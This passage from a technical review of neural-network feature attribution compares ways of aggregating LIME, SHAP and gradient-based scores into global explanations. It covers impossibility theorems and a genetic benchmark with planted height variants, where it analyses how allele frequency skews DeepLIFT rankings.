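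$$I_j^{\text{LIME}} = \sqrt{\sum_{n} |W_{nj}|}$$

The square root compresses the scores but leaves their order unchanged. Van der Linden and colleagues compared this formula with two alternatives. One of them, average importance, divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero score. This removes the advantage of common words, but it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that matters a lot for one class gets a low average if it also appears in documents of other classes.

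Their homogeneity-weighted importance tries to favour words that point to a single class. It computes $I^{\text{LIME}}$ for each class and divides by the total over classes, which gives shares $p_{cj}$. It then measures how evenly these shares are spread, using the Shannon entropy $H_j$, and reduces the score of words whose shares are even:

$$H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}, \qquad I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

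A made-up example with three words from a two-class review dataset shows the difference. The word "the" occurs equally often in both classes, and the other two occur in only one.

| Word | Documents | Size of score in each | LIME importance | Average importance | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| terrible | 20 | 0.40 | 2.83 | 0.40 | 2.83 |
| soggy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

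LIME importance puts "the" first, while average importance puts "soggy" first on the evidence of one document. Only the homogeneity-weighted score puts "terrible" first.

van der Linden and colleagues tested the formulas on two networks. One sorted 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into positive and negative, with an accuracy of 0.85. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with an accuracy of about 0.75. For each formula, they removed the highest-ranked words from every test document one at a time and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. They removed up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post.

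Removing words by LIME importance did only slightly better than removing them at random, and no better for the first few words. Average importance and the homogeneity-weighted score both did clearly better, with average importance slightly ahead on sentiment and the homogeneity-weighted score ahead by a larger margin on the newsgroups. The paper suggests this is because a score against one class is a score for the other when there are only two, whereas with 20 classes a local explanation covers only the predicted class.

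In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023), average importance came last instead. The local explanations were anchors. A word is an anchor for a prediction if the prediction almost always stays the same when a language model randomly replaces other words but keeps that one. For each class, the analyst counts how often a word is an anchor, $A^+(w)$, and how often it occurs without being one, $A^-(w)$.

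Mor and colleagues assume that some of the anchors are mistakes. In their model, an anchor is genuine with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise it is an ordinary word that the algorithm has marked by chance. Estimating the model gives each word the score

$$\tilde q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the score is twice the word's share of all anchors, minus its share of all non-anchors. If "the" makes up 5 percent of anchors and 6 percent of non-anchors, it scores 4 percent. If "terrible" makes up 3 percent of anchors and 0.1 percent of non-anchors, it scores 5.9 percent, so it ranks above "the". A word that accounts for only one of 1,000 anchors scores at most 0.2 percent, so rare words don't reach the top either.

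The word lists from the experiments on tweets and Amazon reviews show both biases. For genuine (non-spam) toy reviews, the top words by average importance included "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", while those by LIME importance included "it", "the" and "to". The top words by the new score included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", but also "it". In tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" fell from the top 20 under LIME importance to 752nd place.

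Average importance probably did badly here because the removal test differed from GALE's. GALE removed the top-ranked words of each document, so a rare word could affect the result whenever it appeared. Mor and colleagues chose 20 words for the whole dataset and left documents without those words unchanged, so removing a list of rare words had almost no effect. Their test suits someone who wants a short summary of the model. However, it did not distinguish their score from LIME importance, and the main evidence for the new score is the word lists.

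They also checked that the words mattered to the classifier. Adding the sentence "It is just a small item" to spam reviews of toys lowered accuracy by 60 percent. When they replaced "small" with "usual", accuracy fell by 8 percent.

The bias towards common words comes from adding up the scores, so it affects gradient-based attributions too. Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021), in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, averaged LRP scores over Yelp reviews and handled rare words by ignoring any with fewer than 20 occurrences. Their classifier was a support vector machine, so they trained a neural network to imitate it and applied LRP to the network. Removing the top 300 words from the LRP list lowered the classifier's recall, the share of bad reviews it caught, by 0.70, compared with 0.39 for a list from plain gradients. One likely reason is that they squared the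 gradients before adding them up over each word's vector, which removes the sign, so the list can't separate words that suggest a bad review from words that suggest a good one.

### Choosing examples instead of averaging

An analyst can also show people a few well-chosen local attributions. SP-LIME, also from the developers of LIME, chooses a set $S$ of examples that together cover the important features. As van der Linden and colleagues describe it, the method gives each set a coverage score, written here with the signs dropped:

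$$c(S) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\,|W_{nj}| > 0 \text{ for some } n \in S\,\big]\, I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

SP-LIME chooses examples by their coverage, which is the total importance of the features that at least one chosen example uses. Each feature counts only once, however many examples use it. Finding the set with the highest coverage is too slow for large datasets, so SP-LIME starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most.

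The chosen examples keep the signs of their attributions and show which features occur together. In a user study by LIME's developers, people who saw these examples chose better between models and between features than people who saw random ones. van der Linden and colleagues object that nobody had tested how well the examples represent the model as a whole.

In the lender's model, applicants B and D both have nonzero scores for all three features, so either one alone covers every feature. After choosing B, SP-LIME gains nothing by adding D, even though B's largest score is for savings and D's is for missed payments. SP-LIME works better when each explanation uses only a few of many features, as with text.

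### Two models with the same global scores

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, independently of each other. One model multiplies them and the other averages them:

$$F(x) = x_1x_2, \qquad G(x) = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The baseline is (0, 0). For $F$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, this gradient changes linearly from 0 to the input's $x_2$, so its average is $x_2/2$ and the integrated gradients score for $x_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$. The score for $x_2$ is the same. For $G$, the scores are $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$.

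| Example | Output of $F$ | Attributions for $F$ | Output of $G$ | Attributions for $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) |

In both models, each feature has a signed mean of 0 and a mean absolute attribution of 0.5. But at (1, −1) the attributions are (−0.5, −0.5) for $F$ and (0.5, −0.5) for $G$. Lowering $x_1$ at that point raises the output of $F$ and lowers the output of $G$, so advice on how to change $x_1$ would be opposite for the two models.

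In both models, each feature scores 0.5 on half of the examples and −0.5 on the other half, so even complete histograms of each feature's scores are identical. The models differ only in that the two scores are always equal in $F$ and unrelated in $G$. Any summary that treats the features one at a time loses this difference, but grouping examples by the similarity of their full lists of scores keeps it, giving two groups for $F$ and four for $G$.

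Signed averages per class also distinguish $F$ from $G$, because they group examples by the model's output. Among examples with an output of zero or less, the signed mean for each feature is −0.5 in $F$ and about −0.17 in $G$. Plain gradients would distinguish them too, with mean absolute values of 1 in $F$ and 0.5 in $G$. These methods work for this pair, but no fixed set of averages can distinguish every pair of models.

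### What a global score implies about one example

The mean absolute attribution does limit how often a feature can matter a lot. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples on which feature $i$ has an attribution of at least $t$ in size is no more than $\Phi_i/t$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{n : \big|\phi_i(x^{(n)})\big| \ge t\right\} \le \frac{\Phi_i}{t}$$

If the mean absolute attribution is 0.02, at most 10 percent of the examples can have absolute attributions of 0.2 or more, because 10 percent at that level would already contribute at least 0.02 to the mean. The share is exactly 10 percent when those examples are at 0.2 and the rest are at zero.

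A feature with a small mean absolute attribution can still have a large score for one person. With 1,000 examples and a mean of 0.02, the absolute scores add up to 20, and all 20 could come from a single example. Only a mean absolute attribution of zero guarantees a zero score on every example in the sample. A signed mean doesn't limit individual scores at all, since scores of 100 and −100 average to zero.

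Averaging attributions makes rare shortcuts harder to find. Suppose a watermark appears in 1 percent of X-rays and has an attribution of 1 when it appears and 0 otherwise. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.01, half that of a feature with an unimportant attribution of 0.02 on every image. An analyst who lists each feature's largest attributions next to its average would notice the watermark.

A feature's mean absolute attribution does not show its sign or rank in a given example. A feature that ranks last overall can rank first for one person, as missed payments do for applicant D. The mean also does not show why a feature has a high score. In Gholizadeh and Zhou's Yelp results, "not disappointed" was among the phrases that pointed most strongly to a bad review, because its score was the sum of the scores of its words. The classifier still gave most of the reviews containing it a good rating,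 possibly because of other phrases.

The guarantee also covers only the sampled data. The 10 percent limit holds approximately for new examples from the same source if the sample is large, but it may not hold for examples from a different source, such as a second hospital with its own watermark.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors it keeps

A local attribution can differ from the intended value because of random error, such as that from Gradient SHAP's random draws, or systematic error in the method. If the random errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, they cause an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ in the signed mean over $N$ examples. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.001 for 10,000.

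Random error is harder to remove from a mean absolute attribution. Suppose a feature's exact Gradient SHAP score is zero on every example, but the random draws add normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dropping the signs makes the negative errors positive, so they can't cancel the positive ones. The mean absolute attribution is then about 0.08, no matter how many examples the analyst uses. Taking more draws for each example reduces this error. When many features have small but similar mean absolute attributions, this noise is worth ruling out first.

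Some ways of combining attributions tolerate noise better than others. Mor and colleagues lowered the confidence the anchor algorithm requires for its decision about each word, which reduced the number of samples needed. Their global word lists were generally better as well as faster to compute, perhaps because their score already allows for mistaken anchors.

Adding examples does not remove systematic error, such as the error in DeepLIFT's scores for the networks $P$ and $Q$. Another source of systematic error is the definition of the right answer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proves that only Shapley values meet certain requirements. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the theorem applies only once someone has chosen a value function, the rule for what the model outputs when it has only some of the features. Two analysts who choose different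 rules can get different rankings, and adding examples would make each more certain of their own ranking without resolving the disagreement.

Exact Shapley values may also be the wrong thing to compute. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in functions of any number of true-or-false variables. The paper uses a technical definition of "irrelevant" from feature selection, and someone who rejects that definition needn't accept the conclusion. Still, the result shows that computing the scores exactly is not enough to settle which features matter.

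Training adds another error that more examples can't fix. If income and savings rise and fall together, one model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on savings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that under these conditions no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable from one model to the next, and order every pair of features. It proposes combining attributions from several trained models. This helps a scientist studying the data more than a bank that has to explain the one model it uses.

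### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether someone can use a local attribution to infer how the model behaves near an example. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, a question researchers call recourse. A hospital may want to know whether changing a watermark would change the output.

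The theorems cover methods that are both complete (they satisfy summation-to-delta) and linear. "Linear" here means that when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

Take a model with one feature, an example at $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, and consider two possible functions:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 1.5x - 2.5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$$

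Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But $g$ rises to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls, so a small increase from $x = 1$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model produced it.

The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour near the example, the function can be changed farther away to give the attribution any desired value. This requires some baselines outside the example's neighbourhood and a family of models flexible enough to contain the changed functions. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

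Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that chooses between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the worst-case probability that the test is right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has a value of 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

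The theorems don't apply equally to all the methods compared here.

| Method | Do the theorems apply? |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes |
| SHAP, in its most common form | Yes |
| Gradient SHAP | Yes, apart from sampling error, since its exact value is integrated gradients averaged over baselines |
| DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | The proof's counterexamples work if the network handles each feature in a separate branch |
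| Saliency, SmoothGrad, LIME | No |
| Gradient times input, LRP | Not in general, since their scores need not add up to the difference from a baseline |

At $x = 1$, the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so saliency distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. It can fail for larger changes, as it does for applicant B's savings, where it is zero.

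*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, and there seems to be no published reply. A defender of integrated gradients could still say that the theorems concern a use the method isn't meant for. Integrated gradients compares an example with a baseline, and the comparison is correct for both $f$ and $g$. This is a good defence of the method, but not of how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

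Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case covered by the theorems, including to trained networks. First, for the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the functions. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the result.

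SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The tabular results are more worrying, because the image tests changed single pixels and hardly anyone relies on the attribution of one pixel.

The theorems also concern a single list of scores, but someone explaining a whole model has many lists. Suppose there are examples at 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The attributions are 0.4, 0.8 and 1 for $f$, but 0.6, 1.2 and 1 for $g$. A plot of attribution against feature value would show the fall in $g$. Averaging the three scores hides the fall, which is a good reason to plot them first. The plot shows the fall this clearly only because there is one feature. When features interact, the same feature value can have different attributions in different examples.

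Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. For a group of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of cases where a small change matters, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the group. For one applicant and one feature, a few runs are often enough, so there seems to be little reason to rely on an attribution instead.

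### Measuring how much explanations vary

A global average describes individual examples well only if their attributions are alike. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how similar they are, called Wasserstein Globalness. It treats each example's attributions as a point and shifts all the points so that their centre is at zero. It then compares them with points spread evenly through a ball large enough to hold the attributions of every method under comparison.

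The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one cloud's points have to move to form the other cloud. If $\mu$ is the centred cloud and $U$ is the even one, then

$$G_p(\mu) = \min_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\big[\lVert a - b\rVert^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the ways of pairing points in the two clouds. Hill and colleagues use $p = 2$ and divide by the value for a method that gives every example the same list. A score of 1 then means identical explanations, and 0 means explanations spread evenly in all directions.

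They chose this distance over simpler measures such as entropy because it reflects how far apart the explanations are. In one of their synthetic examples, dropping the signs raised the score from 0.43 to 0.60 while the entropy stayed the same. Mean absolute attributions are therefore computed from lists that can look more alike than the originals.

The measure separates the two models that have the same global scores. Its definition gives about 0.77 for $G$, whose attributions lie at four corners of a square, and about 1.14 for $F$, whose attributions lie at two opposite corners. The score shouldn't exceed 1, and Hill and colleagues state that identical explanations give the maximum. The score for $F$ exceeds 1 because the measure shifts the cloud of attributions, which puts identical explanations at the centre of the ball. The centre is closer on average to the evenly spread points than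 two clusters at opposite edges are. A high score can therefore mean two opposed groups instead of one shared explanation, and telling them apart requires looking at the attributions.

In experiments on tabular data and images, adding more noise in SmoothGrad pushed the score for similarity between explanations towards 1, so some of that similarity can come from the method rather than the model. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and a smoothed gradient scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on one test of faithfulness, but the smoothed gradient's explanations varied least. When methods are about equally faithful, Hill and colleagues recommend choosing the one whose explanations vary least, because they consider it simpler.

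That advice is risky when the model uses different rules for different examples. Hill and colleagues built a dataset with two clusters, with a different feature separating the classes in each. Integrated gradients found the right feature most often, and its explanations varied about as much as the correct ones. SAGE, which produces one explanation for the whole dataset, was much less accurate because it couldn't represent both clusters.

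The measure also needs a lot of data when there are many features. The main term in Hill and colleagues' bound on the sampling error is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples and $d$ features, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or about 1,000 times as many with ten features.

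## Experiments with planted features

Real data rarely come with a correct ranking of the features, so it is hard to tell whether a global explanation is right. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, complained that researchers had mostly judged gradient-based attributions by eye. Researchers can instead add artificial features to the data, train a network and check where those features rank in the global explanation. Planted features that carry information about the outcome should rank high, and decoys, which carry none, should rank low. Researchers also build entirely artificial datasets, including tables with known subgroups and DNA sequences with known motifs.

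*Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) compares saliency, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP on real genetic data with planted features.

### Planting variants in genetic data

The networks predicted people's height from their DNA. The data came from UK Biobank, a database of about 500,000 volunteers, of whom roughly 300,000 remained after quality checks. Each feature was a genetic variant, a position in the genome where some people have a different DNA letter from most. Everyone has two copies of each position, and the feature's value is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) with the rarer letter. The minor-allele frequency, $p$, is the share of all copies that have the rarer letter. At $p = 0.05$, about 10 percent of people carry the rarer letter.

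Reynolds and Pan removed the effects of age and sex from the heights and trained networks with three hidden layers on more than half a million variants. They then computed attributions for about 33,000 people who were not in the training data and ranked the variants by mean absolute attribution. The baseline set each variant to its most common value, which is zero copies for a rare variant.

One network also received 400 artificial variants, 100 of each type.

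| Type | Relation to height |
|---|---|
| Additive | Each copy has the same effect |
| Dominant | One copy has the same effect as two |
| Recessive | Only two copies together have an effect |
| Interacting | In each of 50 pairs, neither variant correlates with height alone, but the combination does |

To make a variant, Reynolds and Pan started from each person's standardised height $y$ and mixed it with random noise $e$:

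$$z = \rho y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$$

They converted $z$ to the values 0, 1 and 2, using cutoffs that gave the intended frequency, and adjusted the procedure for the other types. The target correlations $\rho$ had absolute values between 0.018 and 0.070, and the frequencies were between 0.05 and 0.20. Recall is the share of planted variants that rank in the top 1 percent, which was 5,530 places. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.01.

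A second network received every real variant plus a decoy version of it. The decoys were real genotypes assigned to the wrong people, so they had the right frequencies but no connection to height. Reynolds and Pan assumed that useless real variants reach the top of the ranking as often as decoys do, which gives an estimate of precision:

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top 1 percent}}{\text{real variants in the top 1 percent}}$$

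For example, a precision of 0.77 means that about 2,200 of the top 11,703 were decoys. The top 1 percent is larger here because this network had about twice as many inputs.

Finally, Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks on the real variants alone, with different starting weights and differently shuffled data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its score across the ten networks by its mean score. The median of this ratio over all variants measures how much a ranking depends on the training run.

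### What the ranking recovered

All methods found every additive variant. The table gives the other results for the top 1 percent. It includes a genome-wide association study (GWAS), the standard linear method in genetics, which tests each variant separately.

| Method | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Interacting recall | Precision | Variation between networks | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
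| Saliency | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Saliency with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
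| Gradient SHAP with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GWAS | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |

The plain gradient did best, which is surprising because the other three methods were designed partly to correct its faults. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP performed almost identically, so for this ranking it would have made sense to choose the one that needed the least compute. Without SmoothGrad, they did no better than chance on recessive variants and worse than the GWAS on dominant ones.

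The networks detected some interacting variants that the GWAS missed. About a fifth of the interacting variants ranked in the top 1 percent under every gradient method, and none did under the GWAS. Mean absolute attributions suit these variants because the effect of one variant in a pair changes sign with the value of the other, so positive and negative attributions could cancel in a signed mean.

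The composite score is the geometric mean of overall recall, precision and a stability score. The stability score is $2^{-v/\tau}$, where $v$ is a method's variation between networks and $\tau$ is the median of $v$ across the methods. Every method gets a stability score close to 0.5, so differences in the composite score come mostly from recall and precision. Overall recall depends on the mix of planted variants. Dominant variants account for about four fifths of the recall gap between saliency and unsmoothed DeepLIFT.

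Saliency's 0.66 and smoothed DeepLIFT's 0.64 are too close to show which method is better. Recall and precision each come from a single trained network, and smoothed DeepLIFT has the higher overall recall, at 0.61 compared with saliency's 0.59.

### Why rare variants may have dropped out

Reynolds and Pan attribute SmoothGrad's improvement to less noisy gradients. The formulas suggest another explanation, which their experiment did not test. DeepLIFT multiplies by the difference from the baseline, and that difference is zero for most people when a variant is rare.

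Suppose the model is linear and variant $i$ has weight $w_i$. Saliency is $w_i$ for everyone, so its mean absolute value is $|w_i|$. With a baseline of zero copies, DeepLIFT gives each person $w_i x_i$. The average person has $2p_i$ copies, so

$$\Phi_i^{\text{saliency}} = |w_i|, \qquad \Phi_i^{\text{DeepLIFT}} = 2p_i|w_i|$$

The DeepLIFT score is $0.10|w_i|$ at $p_i = 0.05$ and $0.40|w_i|$ at $p_i = 0.20$, so two variants with these frequencies and the same effect per copy differ fourfold in importance. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP give the same scores as DeepLIFT in a linear model with one shared baseline. The formula holds for frequencies up to one third. Above that, one copy becomes the most common value, which changes the baseline.

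The planted variants had set correlations rather than set weights. At a given correlation, a rarer variant needs a larger weight, because fewer people carry it. If the network learns the weight that ordinary linear regression would give, then

$$|w_i| = \frac{|\rho_i|}{\sqrt{2p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

For equal correlations, saliency then scores a variant at $p = 0.05$ about 1.8 times as high as one at $p = 0.20$, while DeepLIFT scores the rarer variant less than half as high. Reynolds and Pan penalized large weights during training, which would reduce the extra score saliency gives rare variants.

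This fits the results for dominant variants, which only 10 to 14 percent of people carried and which were ranked against real variants, many of them much more common. The instructions for the researchers' code, thepanlab's *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, include example settings in which dominant variants have the lowest frequencies, 0.05 to 0.08, and the weakest correlations. The GWAS results fit too. The GWAS ranks variants by how strongly they correlate with height, which favours neither rare nor common ones, and its recall for dominant variants was 0.83, between DeepLIFT's 0.39 and saliency's 0.99.

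Precision could drop for the same reason, since a common decoy with a small weight can rank above a rarer real variant with a larger weight.

The explanation holds only if saliency was not multiplied by the input. Reynolds and Pan write that they computed "global attributions" for all the methods, and in Captum, the library they used, that term means attributions multiplied by the input or by its difference from the baseline. But their formula for saliency is the plain gradient, and Captum's documentation describes its saliency function as returning the gradient's absolute value. Multiplying would probably also have brought saliency's results much closer to those of the other three methods.

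### What SmoothGrad's noise does to the multiplication

SmoothGrad could undo part of the frequency weighting by accident. Captum adds noise to the input but leaves the baseline alone. A person with no copies of a variant then differs from the baseline by the noise, and the variant gets a nonzero score. In a linear model with $K$ noisy copies of each input, the smoothed DeepLIFT score for one person is

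$$w_i\left(x_i - x'_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varepsilon_k\right)$$

The mean absolute attribution drops signs, so the noise $\varepsilon_k$ doesn't cancel across people. Non-carriers therefore add an amount proportional to $|w_i|$, which is what saliency measures.

Reynolds and Pan don't report their noise settings. By default, Captum uses five noisy copies of each example, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the difference between having no copies of a variant and having one copy. This table shows the scores for a linear model with that amount of noise. The columns for equal weights are in units of $|w|$, and those for equal correlations are in units of $|\rho|$.

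| Method | Equal weights, $p = 0.05$ | Equal weights, $p = 0.20$ | Equal correlations, $p = 0.05$ | Equal correlations, $p = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 1.77 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad, 5 copies | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 1.11 |
| DeepLIFT with SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

When SmoothGrad averages over five noisy copies, the fourfold gap between variants of equal weight shrinks to a factor of 1.5, and at equal correlations the rarer variant moves ahead. With 50 copies, the noise averages out more completely and much of the frequency weighting returns, so in this model SmoothGrad helps more when it leaves more of the noise in.

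The best evidence for this explanation is that SmoothGrad hardly changed saliency's recall or precision. If SmoothGrad helped mainly by cleaning up noisy gradients, saliency should have improved too. However, Captum takes the absolute value of each gradient by default, so noise that flips a gradient's sign wouldn't cancel across the copies. SmoothGrad may have had little chance to improve saliency for this reason.

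Frequency weighting doesn't explain all the results. Smoothed DeepLIFT found 24 recessive variants, while saliency found 15. Interacting variants have the highest frequencies among the nonadditive types in the example settings, and DeepLIFT's recall for them in the top 10 percent was 0.35, compared with 0.28 for saliency. Frequency weighting would explain this lead, but smoothing should then have narrowed it, and recall only fell to 0.34. The noise probably accounts for part of the improvement, particularly for dominant variants.

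This would be fairly easy to check, because Captum has an option to leave out DeepLIFT's final multiplication. If the explanation is right, DeepLIFT without that multiplication should recover the dominant variants even without SmoothGrad, and using several hundred noisy copies instead of a few should remove most of SmoothGrad's benefit.

### Sensitivity or contribution

If frequency weighting explains DeepLIFT's low recall, the result isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose one variant with $p = 0.05$ adds 1 cm of height per copy and another with $p = 0.20$ adds 0.5 cm. Saliency ranks the rarer variant first because it has twice the effect per copy, while DeepLIFT ranks it second because it adds only 0.1 cm to the average person's prediction, compared with 0.2 cm for the more common one.

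A biologist looking for genes that affect growth would probably prefer saliency's ranking, because a variant's effect on its carriers doesn't depend on how many there are. Someone who wants to know which variants account for the predicted heights in a population needs a ranking closer to DeepLIFT's. Recall counts all planted variants equally, however many people carry them, so it suits the biologist's purpose better. A fairer benchmark would score each method twice, once against each variant's effect per copy and once against its average contribution.

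Saliency also had an advantage here because every variant has the same unit, one copy of a DNA letter, which makes the gradients directly comparable. It would lack this advantage in most tabular datasets.

Saliency's main weakness is that it fails on functions that level off, and the height networks may not have exposed this either. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP gave nearly identical results, which suggests that these networks were close to linear over the relevant range, although the three methods could also share the same errors.

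### Did the network learn what the researchers planted?

Recall can be low because the attribution method missed planted variants that the network uses, or because the network never learned to use some of the planted variants. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the outcome in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation should match the model, even if the model has learned the wrong features.

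The experiments establish which variants were planted in the data, but not whether the network learned them all. Each gradient method found about 20 percent of the interacting variants, perhaps because the network learned only some of the pairs. Recall is still useful for comparing methods on the same network. Saliency found 99 of the 100 dominant variants, so the gap between methods on those variants can't come from the network's failure to learn them.

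Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead remove a component of the input and use the change in the model's output as the right answer. Setting each planted variant to its baseline value and rerunning the network would show which variants the network uses, though this can miss inputs that substitute for each other, as $a$ and $b$ do in $\min(1, a + b)$. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the uncertainty about training by pairing its datasets with models whose internal mechanisms are known, including models with interactions, cancelling effects and sudden jumps.

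Decoys undercount the real variants that rank high without affecting height. Nearby variants tend to be inherited together, so a real variant with no effect of its own often correlates with height because it sits near one that has an effect. Its decoy doesn't, because shuffling breaks the link to the neighbouring variant. The precision figures are therefore probably too optimistic for a biologist looking for causes. They are less misleading about the model, which may really use the variants that have no effect of their own. Reynolds and Pan mention knockoffs, artificial features that preserve these correlations, as an alternative that takes more computation.

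The correlations may also explain some of the variation between the ten networks, since networks can rely on different variants from the same related group. A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, though, because a method that ranked variants by frequency, without using the network at all, would be perfectly stable.

The experiment covers one trait, one type of network and participants who identified as white British. Even its weakest planted correlations are fairly easy to detect in a training set of about 260,000 people, so the results may not hold for smaller effects or smaller studies. Saliency was still the most stable method when the number of hidden layers was changed to two or four, but Reynolds and Pan did not repeat the recall and precision tests on those networks.

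Using a single baseline is probably the most important limitation. Captum recommends more than one for Gradient SHAP. With only one, its exact value equals that of integrated gradients, so their near-tie is unsurprising. Other genetic studies, including *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* and *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, use the average genotype as the baseline and standardise the inputs. In a linear model, these choices change both scores.

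| Method | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, baseline of zero copies | $0.10\lvert w\rvert$ | $0.40\lvert w\rvert$ |
| DeepLIFT, average baseline | $0.18\lvert w\rvert$ | $0.51\lvert w\rvert$ |
| Saliency, number of copies | $1.00\lvert w\rvert$ | $1.00\lvert w\rvert$ |
| Saliency, standardised inputs | $0.31\lvert w\rvert$ | $0.57\lvert w\rvert$ |

Here $w$ is still the effect of one copy. With standardised inputs, saliency also gives rare variants lower scores, so its large lead over DeepLIFT might not appear in those studies.

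### Planted noise in tables

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) ran a smaller test on artificial tables with 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise. A network sorted the rows into three classes. Katakam measured the share of each row's total absolute attribution that went to the noise features, averaged over correctly classified rows.

The paper's own method, AGOP-IxG, combines gradients from many examples to improve the attribution for one. It averages the products of every pair of entries in the gradients $g_n$ of the training examples, which gives a matrix:

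$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^{\top}$$

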